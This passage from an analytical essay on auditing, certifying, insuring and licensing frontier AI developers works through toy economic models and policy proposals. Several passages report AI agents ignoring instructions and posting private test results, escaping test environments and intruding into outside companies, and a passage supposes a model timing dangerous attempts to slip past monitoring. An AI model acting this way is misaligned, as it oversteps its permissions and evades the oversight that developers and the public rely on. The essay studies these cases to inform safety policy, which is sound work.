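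|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 80 | 0.4 | 24 | 16 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.25 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None is high enough |

If outsiders bear a fifth of the harm, as neighbours might when a smoke alarm fails, the surplus falls only from 25 to 24. The loss grows quickly as their share rises, because the producer skips safety work that would have been worth far more than it cost.

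The last two columns show what happens when the certifier charges. At s = 0.2, the producer gains only 1 from being certified, so it won't buy an examination that costs more than 1. A false certificate is still worth 20 to the maker of an unsafe product, so a certifier earning 1 a year has to be very patient to refuse a bribe. Even this assumes that buyers discover every false certificate, which is less likely when the victims are strangers.

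Errors in the test also reduce effort more when some of the harm falls on outsiders. The unreliable test used earlier produced an effort of 0.14 when buyers bore all the harm. When buyers bear less than about 65 percent of it, the only equilibrium is zero effort.

Nobody has measured s for frontier AI, and it must vary with the kind of harm, so the value of 0.2 is only an illustration. With that value, the producer is missing a reward of 80, which has to come from somewhere other than the price buyers would choose to pay.

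### Where customers are the ones at risk

Many harms from AI systems fall mainly on their users. For example, a lawyer whose chatbot invents a legal citation may have to explain it to a judge. For harms like this, s is close to 1 and the comparison with appliances holds much better.

Even then, a certificate pays only if customers understand it. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint without peer review, study two competing developers that can each offer a reliable model or a less reliable one. The reliable model is slower and costs more to make and run. Its developer can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users know what the certificate means. The rest notice only that the model is slow. On average, users therefore see the advantage of the reliable model as

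(share who understand × value of reliability) − cost of the delay

If reliability is worth 100 to a user and the delay costs 20, the average advantage is 50 when 70 percent of users understand the certificate, but zero when only 20 percent do. At 20 percent, both developers may offer the less reliable model, even when having one reliable model on the market would leave people better off overall.

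Zhang and colleagues conclude that different policies solve different parts of this problem. Standard, comparable certificates help more users recognise reliability. A minimum standard removes unreliable models directly, even from uses where errors hardly matter. Legal liability makes unreliable models more expensive for the developer, whether or not users understand them.

A developer usually has to work on reducing both kinds of harm at once. A certificate that rewards it only for reducing invented citations could lead it to move staff away from containing agents, just as the test that covered a smoke alarm's sensor but not its battery could draw effort away from the battery.

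### What business customers will pay for

Many developers sell access to their models to businesses, which build products on them. These businesses may want safety more than individual users do, because an accident can lead to fines or damage their reputation. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer and several competing businesses. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

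The developer first decides how much to spend on making its model safe. It then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. Next, the agencies decide how much safety training to add, and finally they compete for customers. The developer pays nothing when a chatbot causes an accident, but a safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay a higher fee for it.

Tsoy finds that the developer may still spend less on safety than would be best for the industry, because bargaining gives it only part of what it saves the agencies. Example A avoids this problem by assuming that buyers compete and pay full value. If the developer captured only half the value, effort would be 0.25 when customers bear all the harm and 0.05 when they bear a fifth of it. The agencies, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to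 take business from the others.

Safety work by the developer can also replace work by its customers. Suppose each agency wants a total of 100 units of safety training, and the developer's work counts for 40 of them, so the agency adds the other 60. If an audit requirement raises the developer's contribution to 60, the agency adds only 40, and its chatbot is no safer than before. The requirement can still save money, because the developer's work serves every agency. But it makes the chatbots safer only if it raises the developer's contribution above 100.

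In an extension of the model, a regulator moves part of the accident costs from the agencies to the developer. Spending on safety does not change, because the developer passes its share back to the agencies through higher fees. Additional liability can raise safety spending, but it also makes the technology less profitable, which tends to lower that spending.

The model covers errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice but leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly with a well-designed audit. Harm to outsiders affects anyone's decisions only if the agencies are fined or lose customers because of it. Business customers can therefore supply the missing 80 in Example A only if something makes them pay for harm to outsiders.

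### How a weak rule for customers can backfire

A regulator could put that pressure on business customers by setting a minimum standard for the products they build. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a low standard of this kind can make the final product less safe.

The simplest model has a general developer and a specialist, such as a company that adapts the developer's AI system for hospitals. The developer raises safety from zero to some level, and the specialist can raise it further. A party that adds x units of safety pays x². The final product earns revenue equal to its total safety, and the two parties split this revenue, equally in this example.

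Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25, so total safety is 0.5. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. If the developer does nothing, the specialist has to provide all 0.49 itself or earn nothing. It would still make a small profit, so it complies. The developer still receives half the revenue and no longer has any safety costs.

The table adds three other rules to this example.

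| Rule | Added by developer | Added by specialist | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final product at least 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Final product at least 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Developer's model at least 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Developer's model at least 0.5 and final product at least 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

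With these numbers, a standard for the specialist lowers safety if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would rather keep investing and sell a safer product. A standard at or above 0.5, the level the parties would reach anyway, lowers safety only if it is so strict that the specialist gives up.

Legal standards for both parties can leave both better off. Each party pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the extra revenue, so each does too little. A promise to do more would not be credible on its own, since each party would gain by breaking it, but legal standards make both promises binding.

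In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let both parties invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that some weak standard for the specialist will backfire whenever both parties would have invested in performance and safety without regulation. The effect also appeared in simulations where the parties could renegotiate how to share revenue. It did not occur when the regulator set a standard only for the general developer.

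A weak rule can displace safety investment only if someone would have invested without it. The danger is therefore greatest for harms that customers already pay to avoid, and smallest for harms that fall entirely on outsiders. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, which relays a Gizmodo report on this research, mentions third-party safety audits as something a general developer might cut.

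Tsoy finds no such backfiring in his own model. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost function and their less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. A weak rule is also more likely to backfire when the developer receives a fixed share of revenue however much its customer has to spend on safety, as in the example above. In Tsoy's model, a developer that saves its customers the cost of meeting a standard can charge them for that saving.

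### Purchasing rules and licences

Suppose buyers would pay 80 for an unsafe AI product and 100 for a safe one. The unsafe product does 80 of harm to outsiders, so it is worth nothing overall. The premium for safety is still 20, and effort is still 0.1. But a large customer can reward safety by refusing to buy uncertified products.

Suppose a government that accounts for a quarter of sales stops buying uncertified products. A producer that fails the test loses the full price of 100 on those sales and 20 on the rest, or 40 on average. Its effort rises to 0.2, and the surplus rises from 9 to 16. The government pays no more than before for a safe product and only has to be willing to go without an unsafe one.

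A licence extends this rule to every buyer. If nobody may sell the product without passing, a producer that fails loses the whole value of the sale, which is 100. This supplies the missing 80, so effort reaches the efficient level of 0.5.

Requiring a licence can make the producer spend too much on safety if even an unsafe product does more good than harm. Suppose buyers would pay 180 for an unsafe product and 200 for a safe one. The producer would spend 100 to be certain of passing, leaving a surplus of 100. Without the requirement, the surplus would be 109, because unsafe products would still be worth 100 each after subtracting the harm to outsiders.

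A licence also raises the value of a false pass to the producer from 20 to 100. Producers then need the certificate whatever buyers think of it, so a certifier that sells false passes can keep its customers until the government withdraws its approval.

### Liability protection for certified developers

Harmed outsiders can also sue, which gives a developer a reason to be careful even if its customers don't care about the harm. Suppose their claims succeed half the time, so an unsafe product costs the developer 40 in damages on average. Leaving aside the premium that buyers pay, the developer chooses an effort of 0.2. It spends 4 on effort and expects to pay 32 in damages, for a total of 36.

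Some proposals would reward certified developers by protecting them from such lawsuits. The version of California's SB 813 that Weil criticised would have done this for developers that met the standards of an accredited private body. This protection is valuable to developers mainly because an imperfect test can certify unsafe products. With the earlier test, which passes a fifth of bad products, protection removes a fifth of the expected damages, and effort falls from 0.2 to 0.16.

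Weil objects that protecting developers from damages gives them a reason to pass the audit but removes a broader reason to reduce risk. A developer that might have to pay damages gains from any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs, while a protected developer gains only from the precautions that the standard requires. If a protected developer's engineers discover a new danger the day after the audit, fixing it will not save the company any damages.

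Defenders of private certification, as Weil describes them, reply that legislators know less about AI than developers do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They argue that private certifiers are closer to the technology and can keep their standards current, and that the government can withdraw the licence of any certifier that is too lenient. If this works, the requirements for certification will stay close to what reduces the risk. Weil answers that a government able to supervise certifiers this closely would have much less need of them.

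Protection can raise effort where lawsuits are a weak threat. Suppose an auditor can see the developer's effort directly and requires a level of 0.5. Meeting the standard costs 25, less than the 36 the developer would otherwise expect to spend on effort and damages, so it accepts the standard and raises its effort from 0.2 to 0.5. But if another auditor requires only 0.1, the developer can get the same protection for 1. It will choose that auditor, and its effort will fall to half the level that lawsuits alone would have produced.

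Partial protection avoids some of this problem. Under Connecticut's pilot programme, certification would help a company in court without shielding it completely. If certification halved the damages in the example, meeting a standard of 0.5 would cost the developer 35 in total, still slightly less than 36. The developer would also save money by fixing dangers that the standard had missed.

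## Can an audit measure an AI developer's safety well enough to reward it?

Licences and purchasing rules reward a developer for passing an audit, so they work only if the audit can distinguish a safe developer from an unsafe one. The economic models assume that a certifier can observe quality, or at least that everyone knows how often its test is wrong. A laboratory can come close to meeting this assumption for smoke alarms by testing them a few thousand times. The worst failures of frontier AI may be too rare to show up in any affordable number of tests.

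### Harms too rare to count

Suppose a model fails seriously in a share p of its tasks. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean tests, an auditor can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would have made this result less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives a p of about 3/n when n is large. After 10,000 clean tests, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 3,300. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), which uses the same formula, warns against treating zero observed events as proof that the true rate is zero.

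A rate of 1 in 3,300 would mean about 300 serious failures in a million tasks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that large-scale use can make improbable events certain to happen eventually.

Rare failures also weaken the producer's incentive. Suppose a safe model never fails seriously, an unsafe one does once in 10,000 tasks on average, and the developer loses its certificate after a single serious failure. An unsafe model passes 10,000 tests 37 percent of the time. In Example A, that many false passes reduce effort to zero, even if buyers bear all the harm. With 30,000 tests, the unsafe model passes only 5 percent of the time and effort is about 0.45. If the unsafe model failed only once in a million tasks, the certifier would need 3 million tests to get the same result.

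Auditors may be able to estimate rare failure rates without the hundreds of thousands of runs that direct measurement can take. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use the way safety training changes the probability a model gives to each piece of text. This lets them make failures common enough to count in fewer runs, then work back to the original rate. With about 1,000 labelled runs and a preliminary scan that took little compute, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 on versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

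That accuracy would be good enough for many purposes, but the method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many outside evaluators don't have. Reichherzer and colleagues could also check the method only where failures were common enough to measure directly, and an auditor would need it most where failures are too rare for that.

Some dangerous tasks take several steps, so evaluators often start an AI agent at each step in turn to see whether it can get further. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what an auditor can conclude if every attempt fails. In one example, a task has four steps and the agent fails ten times at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the auditor can be 97.5 percent confident that the agent's chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps is at most 1 percent.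 If the agent keeps its progress, as a hacker keeps a stolen password, the same 40 failures support that claim for only 10 attempts.

### From the test to ordinary use

Both conclusions also depend on the assumption that at every point in real use, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of completing the next step is no higher than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the audit does not test this assumption.

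It isn't enough for this to hold on average. Suppose an agent completes each step of a two-step task in 1 percent of attempts. If success on one step is independent of success on the other, it completes both once in 10,000 tries. But success might depend on something that affects the whole task, such as unusually good instructions from a user. The agent could then complete both steps once in 100 tries, although separate tests of each step would give the same results.

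In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are very informative outside the test settings. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary more for a system of several agents than for a single model.

Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release, but received four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

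Tests can still give useful evidence, especially of danger. If an agent completes a hacking task once, the auditor knows it can do so, but a failure may only mean that the auditor gave it poor instructions or too little time. Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task.

Nobody can yet say with confidence how often an audit of a frontier developer gives the wrong result. Buyers in Example A know how often the unreliable test is wrong, so they can calculate how much a pass is worth. Without that figure, buyers who underestimate the rate of false passes will pay too much for certified products, and those who overestimate it will give the developer less reason to be safe.

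### A report on a product that keeps changing

In Example A, buyers receive the product that the certifier examined, but an AI developer can change its product every week. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, even if the developer never retrains the model. The developer might, for example, relax a filter or let the model use a new tool.

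Unlike a smoke alarm, an AI model can also become more dangerous because of other people's work, without any action by its developer. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that outside research may show users how to get more out of an existing model. It suggests new tests after such advances, after significant updates, and when the developer adapts a model for a specialised field.

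If a certificate stays valid for a year whatever the developer does, the developer has a reason to work hard until the examination and then relax. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each certificate name the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and that the auditor flag or downgrade the certificate after any important change. Aviation rules similarly require an organisation that no longer meets the requirements to seek an amendment to its approval.

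It is hard to decide which changes are important, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this yet. If the threshold for suspending the certificate is too high, the certificate will cover a version of the product that no longer exists. If it is too low, even a safety fix could suspend the certificate, and the developer might delay the fix.

### Harm before anything is sold

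The certifier in the models examines a finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another case that OpenAI disclosed a day earlier. An unreleased model had ignored instructions to keep its test results private and posted them publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board.

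Harm before release affects the producer's incentives in the same way as harm to outsiders. Suppose half of the harm that effort could prevent in Example A would occur during development. Even buyers who bear all the harm from the finished product will then pay a premium of only 50 for a safe product, so effort falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A developer earns no premium on a model it never releases, however carefully it contained that model.

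### Errors that nobody discovers

A certifier's reputation keeps it honest only if buyers find out when a certificate was false. With AI, even the developer may not know anything has gone wrong. Mowshowitz, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, notes that Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions into outside companies only when OpenAI's incidents prompted it to check past tests.

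Even when a developer knows of a problem, the public may find out late or not at all. Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed the unauthorised posting at least ten weeks after it happened. California requires the largest developers to send the state regular reports on the risks of using their models internally, but legislators dropped a requirement to publish them. OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack under the California, New York or Illinois laws.

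These conditions make honesty much harder to sustain. When buyers bear a fifth of the harm in Example A, a certifier needs a discount factor of at least 0.95 to stay honest even if buyers discover every false certificate, and at least 0.995 if they discover only one in ten.

Even a well-publicised accident may not show that a certificate was wrong. If an auditor has certified only that serious failures occur in fewer than 1 in 3,300 tasks, a few failures in a million tasks are consistent with the certificate. Buyers would need to know the total number of failures, and how often people had used the model, before they could blame the auditor.

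### Example A with both problems at once

Suppose the certifier uses the earlier test, which passes 90 percent of safe products and 20 percent of unsafe ones, and buyers bear a share s of the harm. If buyers expect a small effort e, they will pay about 438s × e more after a pass than after a fail. The producer responds to that premium with an effort of about 1.53s × e. If that is no larger than e, expected and actual effort both fall to zero. The producer will therefore make an effort only if 1.53s is greater than 1, which means buyers must bear more than about 65 percent of the harm.

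| Share of harm borne by buyers | Effort with a perfect test | Surplus with a perfect test | Effort with the unreliable test | Surplus with the unreliable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 25 | 0.14 | 12.2 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 24 | 0.06 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 22.75 | 0.02 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 18.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

At 20 percent, the only equilibrium is zero effort. Harm to outsiders alone would reduce effort to 0.1 and errors alone to 0.14, but together they eliminate it.

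A better test would help, but it would have to be very accurate. If the certifier never failed a safe product and buyers bore 20 percent of the harm, buyers would support some producer effort only when fewer than 1 in 11 unsafe products passed. The reformed audits in Gujarat, with a false-pass rate of about 14 percent, would not have been accurate enough. To meet the 1-in-11 limit for a model that fails once in 10,000 tasks, the certifier would need to run at least 24,000 tests.

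This result holds for an example in which the price premium is the producer's only reward. Real developers may also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and some of their staff care about safety regardless of what customers will pay for it.

Test errors also weaken rewards much less when those rewards depend less on buyers' beliefs. Under the earlier licence, a product that passes sells for between 80 and 100, and one that fails can't be sold. With the unreliable test, effort is about 0.33 and the surplus about 19, although buyers still bear only a fifth of the harm. Buyers may doubt that a certified product is safe, but the producer still has a reason to make it safe because it loses at least 80 if the product fails the test.

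### Auditing the developer as well as the model

Supporters of AI audits answer many of these difficulties by proposing that auditors examine how a developer works as well as what its model does in tests. An auditor may need millions of tests to measure a very rare failure, but it can find out fairly quickly whether the developer monitors all its agents. Inspecting the developer's practices also covers the period before release.

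Another reason to examine the whole company, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. For example, a developer may control its best-known model well but not an internal tool with wider permissions. Or it may protect the service its customers use but store the model itself less securely, so a thief could run it without the safeguards.

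METR's assessment of four developers in early 2026 is a working example. It covered a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, and included each company's most capable internal models instead of waiting for a public release. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for risks from misbehaving models than the usual assessment of one model at its release.

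Such audits need far more access than a product test. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The audits are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that their lowest level of assurance would cost 300,000 to 600,000 dollars per audit, the next level a million or more, and the two highest several million a year.

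Readers can judge how far to trust an audit's result if the auditor states its level of assurance. At the lowest level, an auditor might report that it found no evidence of a particular hacking ability in three weeks of testing. At the next level, it might confirm that it reproduced the developer's tests and that the developer followed its release rules. Neither statement would rule out a secret training run or sophisticated fraud.

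### What inspecting practices can miss

The theory of testing inputs assumes that the certifier knows which inputs improve the product, but nobody can be equally sure which practices make frontier AI safe. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety plans but, as Transformer points out, not whether the plans are any good. A developer could pass by following a useless plan, and would find it harder to pass if its plan were more demanding.

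Because severe harm is rare, it is hard to learn which plans work. Fires were common enough for the insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories to count them and see which devices caused them. If an AI disaster happens once every several years, auditors can't compare the disaster rates of developers with different practices.

Auditors can, however, test whether particular safeguards work. An auditor might stage 300 attempts by an agent to break a rule and see whether the developer's monitoring system catches them. If it catches them all, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the system misses at most 1 percent of such attempts. METR's assessment drew on a related exercise at Anthropic, in which a tester looked for weaknesses in the company's defences.

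Results of this kind can also strengthen the evidence from clean tests. Suppose an auditor has shown that a model attempts something dangerous in at most 1 task in 3,300 and that the monitoring system misses at most 1 percent of attempts. If the two rates are independent, a dangerous attempt goes unnoticed in at most 1 task in 330,000. The auditor would have needed about a million clean tests to show this directly. But the rates may well be related, since a model that knows how the monitoring works could make its attempts only when the system is likely to miss them.

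Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

Auditors could also learn from near misses, such as an agent escaping its test environment without doing damage. Near misses are more common than disasters, so auditors could find out sooner which practices work. But the developer usually keeps the records. If an auditor gave better reports to developers with fewer recorded near misses, a developer could improve its report by looking for them less carefully.

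## Who else could choose and pay the auditor?

When an audit is hard to check, it matters more who hired the auditor and who loses money if the report is wrong. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may end up approving them without real scrutiny. Their alternatives include payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry-wide levy, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but don't yet recommend any payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

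A new payer may make the auditor more honest without giving the developer any more reason to be safe. In Example A, when buyers bear a fifth of the harm, effort stays at 0.1 even if the report is perfect and honest, because a good report is worth only 20 to the developer. An arrangement meant to raise effort further has to add some of the missing 80 to the developer's incentive.

### Payment by an insurer

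Weil wants the law to make AI developers carry liability insurance. The insurer would then take over the auditor's job. It could employ specialists or hire an independent firm, set the premium according to what they found, and continue cover only if the developer fixed any problems. The insurer has a reason to judge the risk accurately, because it loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much.

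His main example is car insurance. Nearly every American state requires car owners to insure against the harm they do to others, so insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, among other things. Pedestrians have no part in the sale of a car, just as Hugging Face had no part in the testing of OpenAI's agents.

Suppose that an unsafe product in Example A still does 100 of harm and buyers still bear 20 of it. The developer is now liable for another 60, and has to insure against it. The last 20 comes from disasters too large for any insurer to cover. The insurer pays for a perfect audit before it sets the premium, so it charges 60 for an unsafe product and nothing for a safe one. A safe product now earns the developer 20 more from buyers and saves it 60 in premiums, so

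e = (20 + 60)/200 = 0.4

Effort rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the surplus from 9 to 24. Effort stays below the efficient level of 0.5 because nobody rewards the developer for preventing the 20 of harm that can't be insured.

A developer that could pay 60 in damages would choose the same effort without insurance. The insurance requirement matters when the developer couldn't pay. If damages above 10 would bankrupt it, it can lose only 10 in a lawsuit, so it chooses an effort of 0.15. Weil argues that the largest harms from AI greatly exceed what AI companies are worth, so the part of a court judgment above that value adds no deterrence. Compulsory insurance makes an insurer's capital available to pay the judgment.

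Insurance also makes a false report less tempting. A false pass is worth 80 to the maker of an unsafe product, so an outside auditor could accept a bribe of up to 80 and risk only its reputation. An insurer that does the audit itself has to pay 60 in claims after a false pass, so it gains at most 20. If the auditor and the insurer each earn 16 a year, the auditor needs a discount factor of at least 0.83 to stay honest, while the insurer needs only 0.56.

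But the insurer still needs a good test. With the unreliable test used earlier, the premium is only about 13 lower after a pass than after a fail, and effort is 0.06. A developer that had to pay the 60 itself would choose effort of about 0.34, since it would pay for real accidents instead of bad test results. Weil accepts that bearing risk isn't enough to make insurers good verifiers, and says policies should leave developers with part of the cost. If the developer has to pay the first 30 of the 60, effort rises to about 0.25.

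The insurer also loses money only when victims can identify the developer and win in court. If half of their claims succeed, the insurer expects to pay 30 instead of 60, and the developer's effort with a perfect audit is 0.25.

### Losses that insurers can't predict or pay

Insurers usually set premiums from past losses, and frontier AI has little loss history. Weil replies that the industry has often managed without such data. It insured satellite launches before there were any losses to study, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer cover, and it can charge more where the evidence is thin. A developer whose systems are hard to evaluate would then pay more, which gives it a reason to be more open with evaluators.

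Insurers already cover some AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's back policies against losses from chatbot errors. These risks are much smaller than the ones Weil wants insurers to cover. An AI agent's intrusion may also go unnoticed for months, unlike a failed satellite launch, which is obvious at once. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some insurers would rather not cover these risks at any price.

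Weil is less worried about the speed of AI development, because a policy would last a year and cover the developer's whole operation, as commercial liability policies already do. The insurer would reassess the risk for a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, but the existing policy would cover ordinary updates.

Catastrophes are the hardest case. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI disaster could cost as much or more. No private insurer could pay that, so the insurer would be judgment-proof too. Weil concedes that it would then have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect.

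He also suggests ways to spread larger losses. After a nuclear accident in the United States, the operators of all licensed reactors have to contribute to the cost, and frontier developers could do the same after an AI disaster. Each would then have a reason to care how its rivals behave. The government could cover losses above a certain level, as it does for terrorism. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss. If near misses were ten times as common as disasters, a penalty of a tenth of a disaster's cost for each near miss would supply the missing reward, provided that somebody discovered them all.

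Weil's last reply is that precautions against insurable losses, such as stronger containment, mostly prevent catastrophes too. This is plausible, but it doesn't solve the problem, because Example A already assumes that the same effort prevents every kind of harm. If insurers could cover only 20 of the 100 and the uninsurable part were 60, effort would still be only 0.2. The value of compulsory insurance therefore depends on how much of the danger is insurable, which nobody has measured.

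### An industry fund that assigns auditors

In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the inspection bodies now known as TÜV. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) want AI developers to do something similar before their first disaster.

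Each leading developer would pay perhaps 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the time, this came to about 10 to 50 million dollars for a top company, roughly what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. At the costs Brundage and colleagues estimate, even 10 million dollars would pay for several AAL-2 audits.

The fund would both choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and set the assessors' qualifications. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period and giving them a protected way to report interference.

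An assessor could no longer win work by pleasing the developer it examines. It might still try to please the fund, over which developers have some influence. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should convene the founding members and provide the initial money. Developers that disliked the reports could also stop paying, unless a compulsory levy replaced voluntary contributions.

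Like the reform in Gujarat, the plan has a central fund and assigned auditors, but it doesn't include systematic back-checks, so an assessor could still do a superficial job.

A levy does not by itself make safety more profitable, because a developer owes the same amount whether its report is good or bad. In Example A, effort stays at 0.1 unless someone else, such as an insurer or a licensing authority, uses the report to reward the developer.

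### Payment by government or donors

A government can fund its own agency to do the audits. The British AI Security Institute reports over 100 technical staff and 66 million pounds in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has far less. A government agency doesn't lose fees if it writes a harsh report. If it has legal powers, it could also demand access to a developer's systems, which a private auditor can't.

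The weakness of government oversight is that officials don't lose money when they miss something, and politicians may not want them to look. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed years of warnings from government inspectors that the aviation regulator's oversight was inadequate. They also worry that a country with a lead in AI will be reluctant to slow down its own developers.

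Donors have the least reason to want a favourable report, and METR has shown that donations can support serious work. But Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic money unpredictable and too small for the number of assessments they think AI will need. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people, including those in government institutes, were working full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. Donors also can't make a developer give an evaluator access or act on the findings.

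### Safeguards when the developer still pays

Developers may keep paying their auditors because it is simple and they have the money. A fixed fee would stop a developer from paying more for a favorable report, and rotation would limit how much an auditor could earn from any one client. Neither would stop an auditor from being lenient to attract future clients. Gujarat's three-year rotation limit achieved little.

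Back-checks address this more directly if the fine for a false report is large enough. In Example A, a false pass is worth up to 100 to a developer that can't sell without a licence. If a second team repeats one audit in five and always recognises a false pass, the fine has to be at least 500 to make the largest bribe unprofitable. Actual penalties can be far smaller than the losses involved. Scholl reports in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined 745,000 dollars.

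Making auditors liable for their mistakes has a similar effect, but an evaluator with 20 employees could not pay for the damage from a serious accident, so it would need insurance. Hadfield and Clark point out that before the financial crisis, American law deliberately shielded credit rating agencies from liability for errors.

Someone has to organise the back-checks and impose the penalties. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want public assessments of how good auditors are, and suggest that AI companies could help pay for these. That would give the assessors the same conflict of interest as auditors paid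 by the companies they audit, unless the AI companies had no say in choosing the assessors.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose to go further and let private firms regulate developers under a government licence. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such firms would regulate. The two first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). It works as follows:

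1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Each developer has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later.
4. The government checks the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

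Private regulators would compete on cost and convenience but, in principle, not on leniency, because each would have to achieve the required outcome to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition would attract engineers and investors to the problem of testing AI, which they think governments are badly placed to solve.

In their biological weapons example, a government would require every frontier developer to hire a licensed firm to test whether its models could help someone make a dangerous toxin. An expert group would license only firms whose work justified high confidence that the models could not do this. The group would decide for itself what "high confidence" meant and revise its view as the methods improved.

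A government can evaluate regulators of self-driving cars by comparing how many accidents their clients have. Testing firms for frontier AI are harder to evaluate, because the government can't wait for attacks with toxins to find out which firm was careless. It has to judge the firms' methods instead of their results.

### Independent verification organizations

Several recent proposals for independent verification organizations adapt this idea. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary scheme in which developers seek certification to gain trust and a clearer legal position. Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators penalise developers, but Scholl notes that Fathom's version leaves out this power. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

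Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued for a market in verification in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, August 2026). They point out that the public learned of that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. No independent body would have discovered the incidents or could have required disclosure. They argue that a market for verification would move expertise from developers to the firms that check them. They add that METR, Apollo Research and others already have much of the necessary skill, and lack only a system that requires and rewards its use.

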